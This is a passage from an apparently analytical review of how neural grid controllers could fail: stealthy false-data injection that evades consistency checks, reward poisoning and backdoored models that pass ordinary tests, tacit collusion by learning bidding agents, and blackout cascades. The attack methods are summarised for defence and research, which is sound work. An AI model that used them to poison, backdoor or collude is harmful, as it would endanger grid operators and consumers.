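The outcome of such a test depends heavily on what the attacker is allowed to do. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) tested one switching agent on a 14-bus grid in episodes of up to four weeks. A query-based attacker that could change each value by up to 10% at every step did little harm. The agent kept more than 90% of its normal reward and survival time, and changed its action fewer than twice per 1,000 steps.

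A second attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, chose when to attack. It could change readings by up to 10%, or replace up to three of them with zero or a very large number. Its attacks cut both reward and survival time to below 30% of normal. A zero or a very large number is much easier to notice than a 10% error, and even a simple range check might reject it. The study does not show how much damage the attacker could do without such values.

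Tjhay and colleagues took their 10% limit from earlier work, which claimed that state estimation cannot detect smaller changes. But the algebra shows that no single percentage separates detectable changes from undetectable ones.

*Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026), by an IEEE task force, compares the single-jump method on an image classifier and on a network that detects false grid data, where the attack must also pass the consistency check. On the image classifier, a stronger perturbation quickly produces wrong answers with little visible change to the picture. On the grid network, the residual grows with the perturbation and sets off the conventional alarm before the attack succeeds often enough to be useful. The task force adds that researchers have since designed attacks that stay below the alarm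 threshold.

Two other studies from 2026 design the attack to respect physical limits from the start. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) keeps its false data consistent with the full alternating-current equations and the residual at each bus below a threshold. It also preserves the power exchanged with neighbouring grids, where a mismatch might reveal the attack. The attacker knows the network model or a close approximation of it.

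*Stealthy, High-Impact False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid Using Physics-Constrained GAN* (2026) relaxes that last assumption. Its attacker learns from past measurements how power flows and voltages change together, and can alter only the channels it has compromised. The researchers tested the attack against ten machine-learning detectors and the conventional checks. The attack scored 18.69% on a measure that combines stealth with the error caused in the state estimate, compared with 5.61% for the best competing method. This score is useful for ranking attacks, but it isn't the probability that one would succeed on a real grid.

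Both studies measure errors in state estimation, not harmful actions by a controller. In principle, the errors could easily lead to such actions. If a policy reads the estimated state, the error c introduced by the false data perturbs the policy's input. The consistency check rules out many perturbations that the simulated attackers used, but those that pass it have no size limit. A realistic test would restrict the attacker to errors that its compromised meters can produce and measure the controller's effect on the grid.

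Few studies have tested attacks on learned controllers under physical constraints. The survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists a 2022 study by Wan and colleagues that assessed a learned controller for optimal power flow under such constraints. More recent work has concentrated on estimators and detectors. It is therefore uncertain how much of the damage seen in unconstrained tests would still occur if the false measurements had to pass a proper consistency check.

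Checking that inputs are physically possible gives some neural networks little protection. A surrogate for power-flow calculations takes demand and generation as inputs, and many combinations of these are physically possible. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) searched for inputs that would make a surrogate's predicted voltage at a chosen bus wrong by at least 4% of normal. It found them in 64 of 90 attempts, mostly by changing no more than two inputs. If engineers used such a surrogate to screen a controller's actions, the same error could cause them to miss a bad action.

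Besides large residuals, defenders can also look for too little noise, which may indicate artificial data because real meter readings scatter around the true value. *Exposing Noise-Deficiency Signatures of Deep Learning-Based False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) argues that data that evade existing detectors can still differ statistically from normal readings.

Another defence is to keep changing what the attacker has to fool. Chen, Lakshminarayana and Poor (2025), in *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids*, replaced a single neural detector with a varying pool of them and detected up to 94.2% of attacks in simulation. Detection rose above 99% when they added a physical version of the defence. Physical versions typically alter the electrical properties of some lines, making the attacker's knowledge of H out of date. These detectors would warn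 operators about false data, but the controller would still need a safe way to operate without the suspect readings.

### Why not just open the breakers?

An intruder with this much access would have simpler options. Someone who can enter a control centre's systems and send commands can disconnect lines and customers without studying a neural network. Real attacks on power systems have worked this way.

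In December 2015, intruders took remote control of operators' workstations at Ukrainian distribution companies and opened breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers for several hours. A year later, malware sent commands to breakers at a transmission substation near Kyiv and blacked out part of the city for about an hour. Zografopoulos and colleagues cite both attacks as evidence that intruders can use computer access to cause large-scale physical consequences.

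On 29 December 2025, attackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms and a large heat and power plant in Poland. At the farms, they used their access to damage control and communication equipment, not to falsify measurements. Grid companies lost remote contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating. The attack shows that intruders can reach many small sites at once, including the kind from which a controller might get its measurements.

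Chen, Arnold and colleagues argue that their attack is realistic partly by citing a staged attack at Idaho National Laboratory, in which manipulated protective relays pushed a generator out of step with the grid. But that experiment also involved direct control of equipment, so it supports the objection at least as much as it supports their case.

An attacker might still falsify measurements if they can reach meters or a data link but cannot send commands, or if they want to stay hidden. An operator can see a breaker open without an order, and may later use the logs to identify who sent the command. If false data mislead a neural controller, the logs record a valid command from an authorised controller. Investigators might blame poor training or an unusual grid state, particularly if the software saved only the false readings. An attacker who escaped notice could repeat the attack, perhaps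 to raise costs or wear out equipment without causing a blackout.

Staying hidden would be difficult, however, because the real flows and voltages change once the controller acts, and the attacker has to keep falsifying the readings to hide the change. Relays that measure current and voltage locally would still respond to the real values. The attack would also depend on predicting what the controller will do, whereas opening a breaker has an immediate and certain effect.

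Misleading a neural controller is therefore a poor choice for an intruder who already has command access and wants a quick blackout. The case for taking the threat seriously depends on attackers with less access or more patience. Only simulations and argument support that case so far, since none of the Ukrainian or Polish attacks worked by deceiving a neural controller.

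## Poisoned training, compromised suppliers and gaming by market participants

People can influence a learned controller without falsifying its live measurements. They might tamper with its training data or supply a compromised model. Companies that trade power can also shape their bids to exploit how dispatch software responds, sometimes legally.

### How altered training data change a policy

Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that a model learns something wrong. For a policy trained by reinforcement learning, changing the rewards can be enough. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) considers a controller that learns from stored records. The attacker tries to change the recorded rewards just enough that the controller learns a particular policy.

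Suppose a voltage controller learns from 100 records of each of two actions taken when voltage was high. Absorbing reactive power earned an average reward of −1, and doing nothing earned −4. If only immediate rewards matter, the controller learns to absorb reactive power. An attacker who lowers all 100 rewards for absorbing by 3.1 each brings their average down to −4.1, and the controller learns to do nothing. For a rare emergency with four records of each action, the attacker has to alter only four rewards. A policy is therefore easiest to poison for the conditions with the least training data.

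Each change an attacker makes can be small. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (2021) describes an example in which slight changes to the rewards steered a vehicle to a position the attacker had chosen.

Some controllers keep learning while in use, and an attacker could alter the rewards they learn from. *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents attacks that require no knowledge of the learning algorithm or the environment, and tests them on standard control tasks. In *Trustworthy AI-Driven Dynamic Hybrid RIS* (2026), which concerns wireless networks, the attacker reverses or shrinks the reward whenever the controller is doing well, so the controller learns to avoid good actions. A grid company normally calculates rewards inside its own software, so an attacker would need access to that software or to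 the data it uses.

Training data can also go wrong without an attacker. Stewart and colleagues list, among other risks, outage software that learns from dispatchers' corrections. If dispatchers repeatedly override it in the same way, it could start to give rural areas a lower priority.

### Why a backdoored model can pass ordinary tests

A backdoor is hidden behaviour set off by a chosen input, called the trigger. To plant one, an attacker adds training examples that pair the trigger with a wrong answer. The model learns its normal task from the other examples, so it does well on tests that don't include the trigger. An early study, *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), required its poisoned models to stay more than 95% accurate on clean test data.

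*Execute Order 66* (2022) planted backdoors in reinforcement learning agents that play Atari video games. After training on slightly altered data, the agents played well until they encountered a trigger, either a particular state of the game or a faint watermark on the screen. If the same method worked on a grid controller, the trigger could be a real state of the grid, such as an unusual combination of power flows. The attacker could wait for that state to occur without falsifying any readings.

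*Physics-Constrained Backdoor Attacks on Power System Fault Localization* (2022) tested backdoors on models that work out where a fault has occurred on a simulated 68-bus grid. These models diagnose faults and don't control equipment. With 10% of the training data poisoned, or about 130 cases, the trigger made all three types of model report the attacker's chosen location more than 98.4% of the time on average. Accuracy without the trigger fell by different amounts:

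| Type of model | Fall in ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fully connected neural network | 0.04% |
| Convolutional neural network | 1.81% |
| Support vector machine (not a neural network) | 9.31% |

There were only about 330 test cases, each making up 0.3% of the total, so an engineer could not notice a fall of 0.04% in one test, though a fall of 9% might make them suspicious. The attack also worked with less poisoned data if the trigger was more conspicuous. With 1% of the data poisoned, or about 13 cases, success against both neural networks rose rapidly as the trigger changed more of the inputs. This trigger is a pattern added to the inputs, so an attacker would still have to get it into the live data.

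According to the review *Data Poisoning* (2024), researchers have also poisoned models that predict a power plant's output, detect electricity theft or identify bad measurements. A poisoned bad-data detector could mislead even a sound controller by letting through readings it should have rejected.

### Defences against poisoning

Stewart and colleagues recommend that grid companies encrypt their data, authenticate their sensors and watch for strange outputs. Encryption and authentication make it harder for an outsider to alter records, but they cannot correct data that were false from the start or that a supplier poisoned before delivery.

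Engineers can also inspect the training data. If 13 of roughly 1,300 cases are poisoned, an engineer who examines 100 at random has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one. Recognising it is difficult if the attacker has kept the altered case physically plausible.

Stewart and colleagues also recommend running several models with different designs, or keeping a conventional controller as a backup. A trigger planted in one model is unlikely to affect a model trained separately on other data, so a sudden disagreement between them would be a warning. This protection is much weaker if both models were trained on the same poisoned records.

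These recommendations do not include measured detection rates. The 2021 survey found that very few studies had examined defences against reward poisoning, although attacks were already well documented. A company that cannot rule out a backdoor can still limit the harm by checking each proposed action before it is sent to equipment.

### Who can inspect a supplied model

What a grid company can inspect depends largely on which of Stewart and colleagues' three adoption routes it takes, because the route affects who holds the model and its training data:

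| Route | What the grid company can usually inspect | What is usually out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Built in-house | Its own training data, the weights and every version | The data behind any pretrained model it started from |
| Bought as a product | Outputs, its own test results and whatever the contract covers | The weights, the supplier's training data and the reasons for each update |
| Embedded in a device | How a sample device behaves in a laboratory | The weights, the chip's design and often the inputs behind each decision |

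One product can involve two of these routes. Dairyland Power Cooperative, a US electricity cooperative, built the generative AI platform VoltWrite and now offers it to other rural cooperatives. Dairyland can examine the system directly, while its customers depend on what Dairyland shows them.

Embedded models are the hardest to check after an incident. The company Utilidata puts its software and an NVIDIA chip inside smart meters. One of its executives told Utility Dive that the software reads raw grid data 32,000 times a second. That is nearly 2.8 billion readings a day from one meter, probably far more than a utility would store, so investigators might be unable to recover the model's inputs.

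A company that builds its own model may still start from a pretrained one and retrain only the final layers on local data. A backdoor in the earlier layers could survive because this retraining does not change them. The company may also depend on outside developers and specialised chips. Stewart and colleagues warn that a foreign supplier could embed malicious code or create a lasting dependence on its maintenance.

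A supplier can also change a model after delivery. If the model runs in the supplier's cloud, the supplier can replace it without the customer installing anything. A digital signature on an update shows that it came from the supplier unaltered, but not that the supplier's training data were sound. The customer's usual test cases would miss a new backdoor if they didn't include the trigger, and a bad update could reach many sites at once.

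Stewart and colleagues suggest reserving public cloud hosting for uses where a failure would do little harm. They also observe that many small utilities have moved to the cloud faster than large ones because they face less regulation.

Stewart and colleagues' appendix describes hypothetical scenarios for ranking risks. In one, a maintenance model suppresses warnings about certain faults. In another, a controller disables protection when small generators and batteries supply much of the power. In a third, somebody copies the software that dispatches these small generators and batteries, then uses the copy to predict dispatch decisions and profit from them.

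### Exploiting a dispatch system through bids

A company that bids every day can learn from the prices and dispatch that follow each bid, so it does not need a stolen copy. It needs to learn almost nothing if the grid cannot do without its plant. In the earlier example of a city with a full line, only the local plant can supply the last 300 MW, at a cost of €80 per megawatt-hour. If its owner bids €200, the dispatch software still has to use the plant. In a market that pays each plant the price at its location, the owner's profit rises from zero to €36,000 an hour. An owner with several plants can also push up the price by reporting one of them as unavailable, which leaves operators with less reserve.

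A learned component could create further opportunities to game the market. If a surrogate model tends to schedule a plant for too much output when bids have a certain shape, the owner might find the pattern by trial and error. Large consumers could also influence forecasts. For example, a factory that is paid for using less power than a learned model forecasts can raise the forecast by using more power on the days the model learns from. The factory's readings would be accurate but would have much the same effect as poisoned data.

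These two possibilities are only arguments. The studies of electricity markets below concern learned or automated bidding into markets that conventional optimisation clears.

### Learned bidding and tacit collusion in simulation

Companies that agree to raise prices form a cartel, which is illegal. In tacit collusion, they keep prices high without any agreement. Suppose two plant owners each earn €100 an hour while both bid high. One could undercut the other and earn €150 for an hour, a gain of €50. If the other retaliates with low bids for the next two hours, and each earns only €60 an hour, the one that undercut loses €80. Software that learns from experience that undercutting loses money overall will keep bidding high.

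*AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) looked for this behaviour in a simulated seven-bus market with four generators. A separate reinforcement learning agent bid for each generator. Each agent received data on its own output and profit and on the price at every bus, but not on the other agents' bids. The researchers trained the agents in 18 versions of the market, which differed in demand, costs and whether the lines had capacity limits.

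Prices were only modestly above the competitive level when the lines had no limits, and much higher when they did. High prices alone do not prove collusion, since a plant behind a full line can charge more without any help from its competitors. The researchers therefore chose three suspicious versions for closer tests:

- They forced one generator to undercut the others, to see whether the others would lower their bids in retaliation and later raise them again.
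- They retrained the agents with very little memory and almost no weight on future profits, which should make collusion harder to sustain.
- They let the generators take turns choosing their most profitable bid, to see whether an early gain would lead to lower profits later.

Results from the two low-demand versions fitted tacit collusion on all three tests. Those from the medium-demand version did not fit it on any of them, and the researchers attribute that version's high prices to ordinary market power. Even in the low-demand versions, the short-sighted agents did not consistently bid lower than before, although they stopped retaliating, so line limits explain part of the high prices in those versions too.

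The simulation probably made coordination easier than it would be in practice. Demand, costs and the grid stayed the same for 100,000 rounds. During training, the networks that rated each agent's actions could use information about the whole market, which competing companies would not normally share. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou say the results are not conclusive.

*Tacit algorithmic collusion in deep reinforcement learning guided price competition* (2024) found low to moderate collusion among simulated electric-car charging hubs, depending on the learning algorithm. Earlier studies of similar pricing games had found levels of collusion ranging from none to high.

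### Shared bidding software in Australia

Competitors may also stop competing because they use the same software. *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) studies this using real bids from large batteries in Australia's National Electricity Market. Battery owners set general goals, such as how much risk to accept, and the software calculates and submits the bids. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software Eschenbaum could identify.

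Eschenbaum changed one battery's bid so that it would offer more power at a lower price, then recalculated the market outcome. If the owner would have earned more, the actual bid needs an explanation. One possibility is that the software was maximising

owner's profit + λ × profits of other owners' batteries on the same software

It counts only the owner's profit when λ = 0 and gives the competitors' profits equal weight when λ = 1. Suppose a lower bid would have earned the owner $100 but cost the competitors $150. Rejecting that bid makes sense only if 100 − 150λ is zero or less, so λ must be at least 2/3.

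For both products, the estimate of λ was 0.75 or higher when the product ran roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Eschenbaum found no such effect below 30%, and above 70% there were too few cases with several owners to tell. Competing owners received 83% of the profits that the restraint protected. Eschenbaum estimates the cost to consumers at about $5.5 million a year, apparently in Australian dollars. This is small for a market that covers several regions, but it could grow as more batteries connect.

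Eschenbaum also tested whether the high bids only looked like mistakes in hindsight. The effect was strongest in bids submitted within 15 minutes of dispatch, when forecasts are most accurate, which makes that less likely. In all 500 comparisons, the batteries that shared software explained the bids better than groups of similar batteries on different software.

Hidden costs, such as battery wear, are harder to rule out. According to the paper's conclusion, hidden costs could explain the bids only if they exceeded a benchmark of about $11 per megawatt-hour in every range where the effect appears. But in the detailed results, the hidden cost needed is only $8 for Fluence Mosaic at shares of 30% to 40%, so hidden costs could explain the bids in that range. The evidence comes from bids and market outcomes, which cannot show whether a neural network chose the bids or whether either company meant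 its software to protect other customers.

### Whether market rules already deal with this

Electricity markets already have rules against manipulation. Market operators receive every bid, many markets cap prices, and investigators can compare a plant's reported availability with its operating records. These safeguards work best against false reports and explicit agreements, and they apply whether a person or a neural network chose the bid.

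They are less suited to tacit collusion, because there is no agreement to find. Regulators also usually measure market concentration by ownership, so they would count the Australian batteries as independent competitors even though they share software. Regulators could also measure concentration by software provider, and Eschenbaum's study shows that such monitoring is possible with largely public market data.

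However, publishing more data does not always increase competition. In July 2025, the Australian market began publishing more information about how much energy batteries were storing. Eschenbaum found that batteries then responded better to shortages and surpluses, but bids from batteries using the same software also moved more closely together.

Eschenbaum measured harm to consumers' bills, not to grid security. A battery that bids too high is still available to operators at that price, but a plant falsely reported as out of service may be missing from their plans when they need it.

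## How a wrong control action can become a blackout

Bad training, false measurements or a backdoor can lead a controller to a wrong action, but the grid usually withstands a single mistake because operators keep spare capacity and relays disconnect endangered equipment. A blackout occurs only if the first outage causes others. Outages spread in three main ways: power shifts from a failed line onto neighbouring lines, voltage falls or rises out of control, or frequency drops until power plants disconnect.

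### Overloads that move from line to line

Suppose a city needs 300 MW. Three identical parallel lines, each rated at 120 MW, connect it to a distant plant. A more expensive local plant can supply whatever the lines do not.

| Total flow on the lines | Each line with all three working | Each line after one failure | Last line after two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 MW | 80 MW | 120 MW (100% of rating) | 240 MW (200%) |
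| 300 MW | 100 MW | 150 MW (125%) | 300 MW (250%) |

When the three lines carry 240 MW in total, the grid satisfies N-1 security, because if one line fails, the other two can just carry the flow. At 300 MW, each line carries 100 MW and looks safe, but if one fails, the other two must carry 150 MW each, which is more than they can handle. If one of those trips, the last line receives all 300 MW and will almost certainly trip too.

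If distant power is €30 per megawatt-hour cheaper than local power, running the lines at 300 MW instead of 240 MW saves €1,800 an hour, or nearly €16 million a year. A controller whose reward counts only cost and present overloads would choose 300 MW. This is reward misspecification, and engineers could fix it here by adding a penalty for the overload that one failure would cause, max(0, F/2 − 120), where F is the total flow. The penalty is 30 at 300 MW and zero at 240 MW. Without it, the mistake could go unnoticed for years, because lines rarely fail and the operating record would show low costs and no overloads.

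After the first failure, the outcome depends largely on time. A line at 125% of its rating takes minutes to overheat, so operators who notice can raise the local plant's output and cut the flow by 60 MW. They lose that chance if a relay disconnects the line first. NERC, North America's grid reliability organisation, recommended in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) that certain backup relays not trip at or below 150% of a line's emergency rating. If 120 MW were the emergency rating in this example, relays with that margin would leave the two lines connected at 125%, at least while voltage stayed close to normal.

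### Voltage that runs away in either direction

Voltage collapse is a progressive decline in voltage that continues until the grid can no longer keep it stable. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, it begins with a shortage of reactive power and can develop within tens of seconds or minutes. Lines consume more reactive power as their current rises, and capacitors produce less as voltage falls. At 90% of normal voltage, a capacitor bank delivers only 81% of its usual output.

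Transformers can worsen a voltage decline even when they work as designed. When voltage drops, a transformer with automatic taps restores it on the customers' side, so customers draw full power again and the transmission voltage falls further. *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), from the US research institute EPRI, notes that this happened in the 1978 blackout in France. Some grids now block tap changes during a voltage emergency.

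Voltage can also rise uncontrollably. Lightly loaded lines produce more reactive power than they consume, which raises the voltage unless plants or other equipment absorb the surplus. If a plant disconnects to protect itself from high voltage, it stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises further at neighbouring plants and they may disconnect too.

### Frequency that falls until plants disconnect

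When a shortage of generation lowers the grid's frequency, relays disconnect blocks of customers, a step called load shedding. If they disconnect too few, frequency can fall so far that power plants disconnect to protect their machinery, which worsens the shortage.

In the earlier inertia example, the 30 GW grid's frequency falls at 0.31 Hz per second after a 1.5 GW loss. If another 1.5 GW of rotating generators disconnects, the shortage doubles and the remaining machines hold less kinetic energy, so the rate rises to about 0.66 Hz per second.

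A control action that stops one of these processes can worsen another. The East China agents described earlier corrected frequency but sometimes left lines overloaded. Disconnecting customers helps when frequency is low, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which raises voltage. This conflict mattered in Spain's 2025 blackout.

### North America, August 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout left up to 50 million people without power in eight US states and Ontario, according to the Power System Outage Task Force's *Task Force Releases Report on Reducing Power Outage Risk* (2004). It began around Cleveland and Akron in northern Ohio, on the utility FirstEnergy's grid, and developed slowly for most of the afternoon.

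| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 13:31 | The Eastlake 5 generating unit trips, and voltage at the Star substation falls to 97.3% of normal |
| Shortly after 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software fails |
| 15:05 | The Harding–Chamberlin line trips, and voltage at Star falls to 95.9% |
| 15:41 | The Star–South Canton line trips, although it is not overloaded |
| 16:00 | The Cleveland-Akron area has no reactive reserves left |
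| 16:05:57 | The cascade begins to spread beyond the area |

The task force's report, quoted in eWeek's *Blackouts Begin at Home*, explains that the alarm failure was especially harmful because the operators did not know about it. They had no reason to find the lack of alarms suspicious. The state estimator at MISO, the organisation that oversaw reliability in the region, was also not working effectively. NERC found that both failures contributed to operators' poor awareness of the state of the grid.

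Operators told investigators that the voltage readings they did have were typical for a warm summer day. FirstEnergy allowed voltage to fall to 90% of normal and set its alarms at 92%, while most neighbouring operators used a minimum of 95%. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that the 90% limit was inadequate for secure operation. Reactive reserves, the extra reactive power that generators can still produce, would have given a better warning. Neighbouring areas still had plenty, but reactive power does not travel far enough for that to help.

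A neural controller could easily have missed the same warning. Grid Mind's reward, for instance, penalises only voltages outside the range 95% to 105%, so a voltage of 95.9% would have incurred no penalty. The training simulator could have been wrong too. NERC found that customers' equipment was absorbing much more reactive power than in the planning and operating models. FirstEnergy had also tested the effects of single failures under essentially one set of summer conditions, which were much less demanding than those on the day of the blackout.

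After the Star–South Canton line failed in mid-afternoon, cancelling every transfer across northeast Ohio that did not involve FirstEnergy would have relieved Sammis–Star, another critical line, by only 59 MW, or 4%. The task force concluded that only disconnecting customers within the Cleveland-Akron area could have reduced the local line loadings and made the voltage more secure. FirstEnergy had no scheme there to disconnect customers automatically when voltage fell. NERC judged that such a scheme would very probably have confined the outage to that area.

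### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025 developed much faster. The following timeline comes from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the official investigation, and from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* (2026), a longer account of the investigation's findings.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two episodes of oscillation; operators damp them by reducing exports and reconnecting lines, and voltage rises |
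| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises again as large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, cutting off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Another 928 MW disconnects across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
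| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France stops, and the grid collapses |

The loss of synchronism came 22 seconds after the Granada trip. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, the mainland grids lost all the load they were supplying, 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

The central failure was in voltage control. Spanish rules required renewable plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, regardless of voltage. A solar farm that absorbs 20 units of reactive power at 100 MW absorbs only 12 at 60 MW. So when plants cut their output, they absorbed less reactive power just as voltage was rising. Some conventional generators also absorbed less than the rules required.

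Operators could lower the voltage with shunt reactors, coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when voltage was temporarily low. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was connected, and operators had no time to connect the rest. The expert panel's simulations indicate that a larger reactive power margin could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have kept Iberia in step with the rest of Europe.

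Some of that margin had disappeared the day before. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025) describes how a generating unit in Andalusia became unavailable on the evening of 27 April. Another unit replaced it overnight, but in the morning the Spanish operator's security assessment found no need for a replacement for the rest of the day. EPRI says the number of scheduled units able to control voltage was the lowest recorded in 2025. The Spanish power companies Iberdrola and Endesa paid for EPRI's review and had a stake in who was blamed, but its findings on the shortage of voltage control agree with those of the official investigation.

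Operators also could not monitor or control most small rooftop solar systems, many of which seem to have disconnected as voltage rose. Records account for about 930 MW lost in the last group of disconnections, but Gouverneur notes that the change in frequency implied a loss of more than 1,100 MW.

Frequency then fell to 48 Hz and relays began to disconnect customers, the news site Carbon Brief reports. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says that this load shedding worked correctly on its transmission grid, though it lacked the data to judge what happened on local networks. But the scheme was designed for a shortage of generation, and the underlying problem was high voltage. A Spanish announcement in WattClarity's *News Release on the blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* suggests that load shedding may have added to the rise in voltage by further reducing the load on the lines.

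### Where a learned controller could make things worse

Investigators of the two blackouts blamed hand-written rules, manual switching, relay settings, failed conventional software, poor planning and, in Ohio, untrimmed trees, so neither blackout is evidence against neural controllers. No official investigation is publicly known to have attributed an outage to a neural controller. This is only weak evidence that neural controllers are safe, because few of them directly control transmission equipment.

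The two cases show how a learned controller could start a cascade by using up the margin that would have absorbed the next failure, as in the three-line example. This loss of margin is harder to see with reactive power than with line flow. Suppose a controller holds voltage at 100% by calling on generators that can supply another 100 units of reactive power, and the region's needs grow by 10 units every ten minutes. Operators see a steady voltage for 100 minutes. Then the generators reach their limit and, with no reserves left, voltage starts to fall. Conventional voltage regulators hide a shortage in the same way, which is why control rooms need to display reserves as well as voltage. A neural controller that coordinates a whole region could hide the shortage more thoroughly, since it can draw on every reserve before any one location shows a problem.

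A controller could also speed up a cascade by taking a normally correct action in unfamiliar conditions where it does harm. In Spain, the standard response to oscillations damped them but raised the voltage. Operators had also set the direct-current link to France to carry a fixed amount of power, which helped to damp the oscillations, but the link kept exporting that power even after Iberia was severely short of generation. A neural controller trained on the same operating practices would probably have learned the same actions. It could have learned better ones in a simulator only if somebody had thought to include an overvoltage cascade, and Europe had never had a blackout of that kind.

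### When the controller and the relays disagree

A relay can undo a controller's plan in a fraction of a second. The controller may have been trained with different limits from those the relays enforce.

The backup relays that NERC criticised detect short circuits on distant lines by dividing voltage by current, because a short circuit lowers voltage and raises current. Suppose the result is 1.0 in normal operation and the relay trips below 0.6. If voltage falls to 85% of normal and current rises to 150%, the result is 0.85 / 1.5, or about 0.57, and the relay disconnects the line even though there is no short circuit. During the 2003 cascade, relays of this type disconnected lines that could have carried the extra current for the short time needed. A controller designed around only the lines' thermal limits would not have accounted for these disconnections.

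Voltage limits were also misleading in Spain. The 400 kV grid could run at up to 435 kV, and some plants had to stay connected only up to that same level, so there was almost no gap between permitted operation and forced disconnection. Some plants tripped at lower voltages. When the transformer near Granada disconnected, the voltage on its transmission side was 417.9 kV. EPRI explains that rapid changes on the 400 kV side could cause overvoltage on the 220 kV side, where the protection acted. A controller that monitored only the 400 kV grid and used the official 435 kV limit in its reward would have had an apparent margin of about 17 kV when the cascade began.

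Engineers would need to know the actual relay settings to put them into the simulator. Power Magazine reports that many plants' protection settings did not match the requirements, and that some plants tripped instantly when they should have waited for a brief voltage spike to pass. Even an accurate list goes out of date when a plant owner changes a setting.

Delays between readings make the disagreement worse. A dispatch controller that receives data every five minutes would have had at most one update between the first voltage rise at 12:32 and the collapse. If its last reading was from 12:30, it could have sent commands suited to grid conditions that had already changed.

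### Withdrawal at the worst moment

Handing control back to people when a neural controller meets unfamiliar conditions is sensible, but the handover can disturb the grid. Suppose a controller has set 100 solar inverters to absorb 3 units of reactive power each. If it shuts down and every inverter returns to a default of zero, the region loses 300 units of absorption at once. If voltage was already high, this could start the same chain of disconnections as in Spain. Designers can avoid the sudden loss by having the inverters keep their last settings, or respond to their own voltage readings, until another controller takes over.

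Operators who are handed control may not have time to use it. A handover in the last 22 seconds before the Iberian blackout would have been useless. Cassiadoro and colleagues say that a major disturbance can set off hundreds or even thousands of alarms. Operators may also be busy before the emergency begins. On the morning of the Iberian blackout, they had already carried out more than 100 manual switching actions that affected voltage, according to EPRI. The software that checks the effects of such actions typically runs every five or ten minutes, so rapid switching can outpace it.

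The Ohio alarm failure suggests that a controller that stops working without a visible warning may be more dangerous than one that shuts down openly, because operators would go on relying on it. They need a signal that changes regularly while the controller is working, so that they can tell something is wrong when it stops changing.

### Fast automatic action can stop a cascade

The strongest argument for automatic emergency control is that people acted too slowly in Spain and did too little in Ohio. The expert panel recommended switching shunt reactors automatically, and ENTSO-E says that solutions to the problems it found are already technically feasible.

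Automatic switching has a good record elsewhere. In Sweden in 2022, a fault on one side of a transformer lasted seven seconds, and 35 devices that supply or absorb reactive power switched automatically in quick succession. Voltage briefly went too low and too high, but EPRI credits the automatic switching with helping to prevent a collapse and keep customers supplied. The French grid operator RTE automatically controls about half of its comparable equipment.

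Load shedding also works well against the danger it was designed for. In August 2019, it helped save the British grid during a frequency emergency. According to *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, the event cut off more than a million customers for nearly an hour. The rest of the country kept its supply. In July 2021, Iberia's grid separated from the rest of continental Europe's after what ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, describes as a failure of communication between the emergency services and the grid operator. Some customers lost power, but the peninsula did not black out.

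All of these schemes follow rules that engineers wrote. They are evidence for automation, but not that a neural network would do better. In Spain, a simple local rule that anybody could read, such as connecting a reactor whenever voltage passed a threshold, might have been enough.

### What learning could add to load shedding

The case for learned control is stronger where a fixed rule often disconnects the wrong amount of load. Suppose a 30 GW grid loses 2 GW of generation, and each stage of load shedding disconnects 1.5 GW. If the remaining plants don't make up any of the loss, the first stage falls 0.5 GW short. The second brings the total to 3 GW, 1 GW too much, which could push frequency and voltage too high.

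A more precise scheme could estimate the loss from how quickly frequency starts to fall. Rearranging the earlier formula gives:

ΔP = 2 × H × S × (df/dt) / f0

If H × S is 120 GW-seconds and frequency is falling at 0.417 Hz per second, the estimated loss of generation is 2 × 120 × 0.417 / 50, or 2 GW, and the scheme can disconnect that much demand. But the estimate depends on knowing the inertia. If solar power has replaced some rotating plants and H × S is really 80 GW-seconds, the same loss makes frequency fall at 0.625 Hz per second. A scheme that still assumes 120 would estimate a loss of 3 GW and disconnect 50% too much demand.

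A neural network could learn to combine frequency with other readings, such as which plants are running and how sunny it is. It could also learn which districts to disconnect. Disconnecting a district that uses 500 MW but produces 200 MW from rooftop solar relieves the grid of only 300 MW, because the solar power is lost too. EPRI reports that load shedding has increasingly fallen short of expectations in major events over the past five years, and suggests growing local generation as one reason. Several operators have already redesigned their schemes to adapt to changing conditions, which does not necessarily require a neural network.

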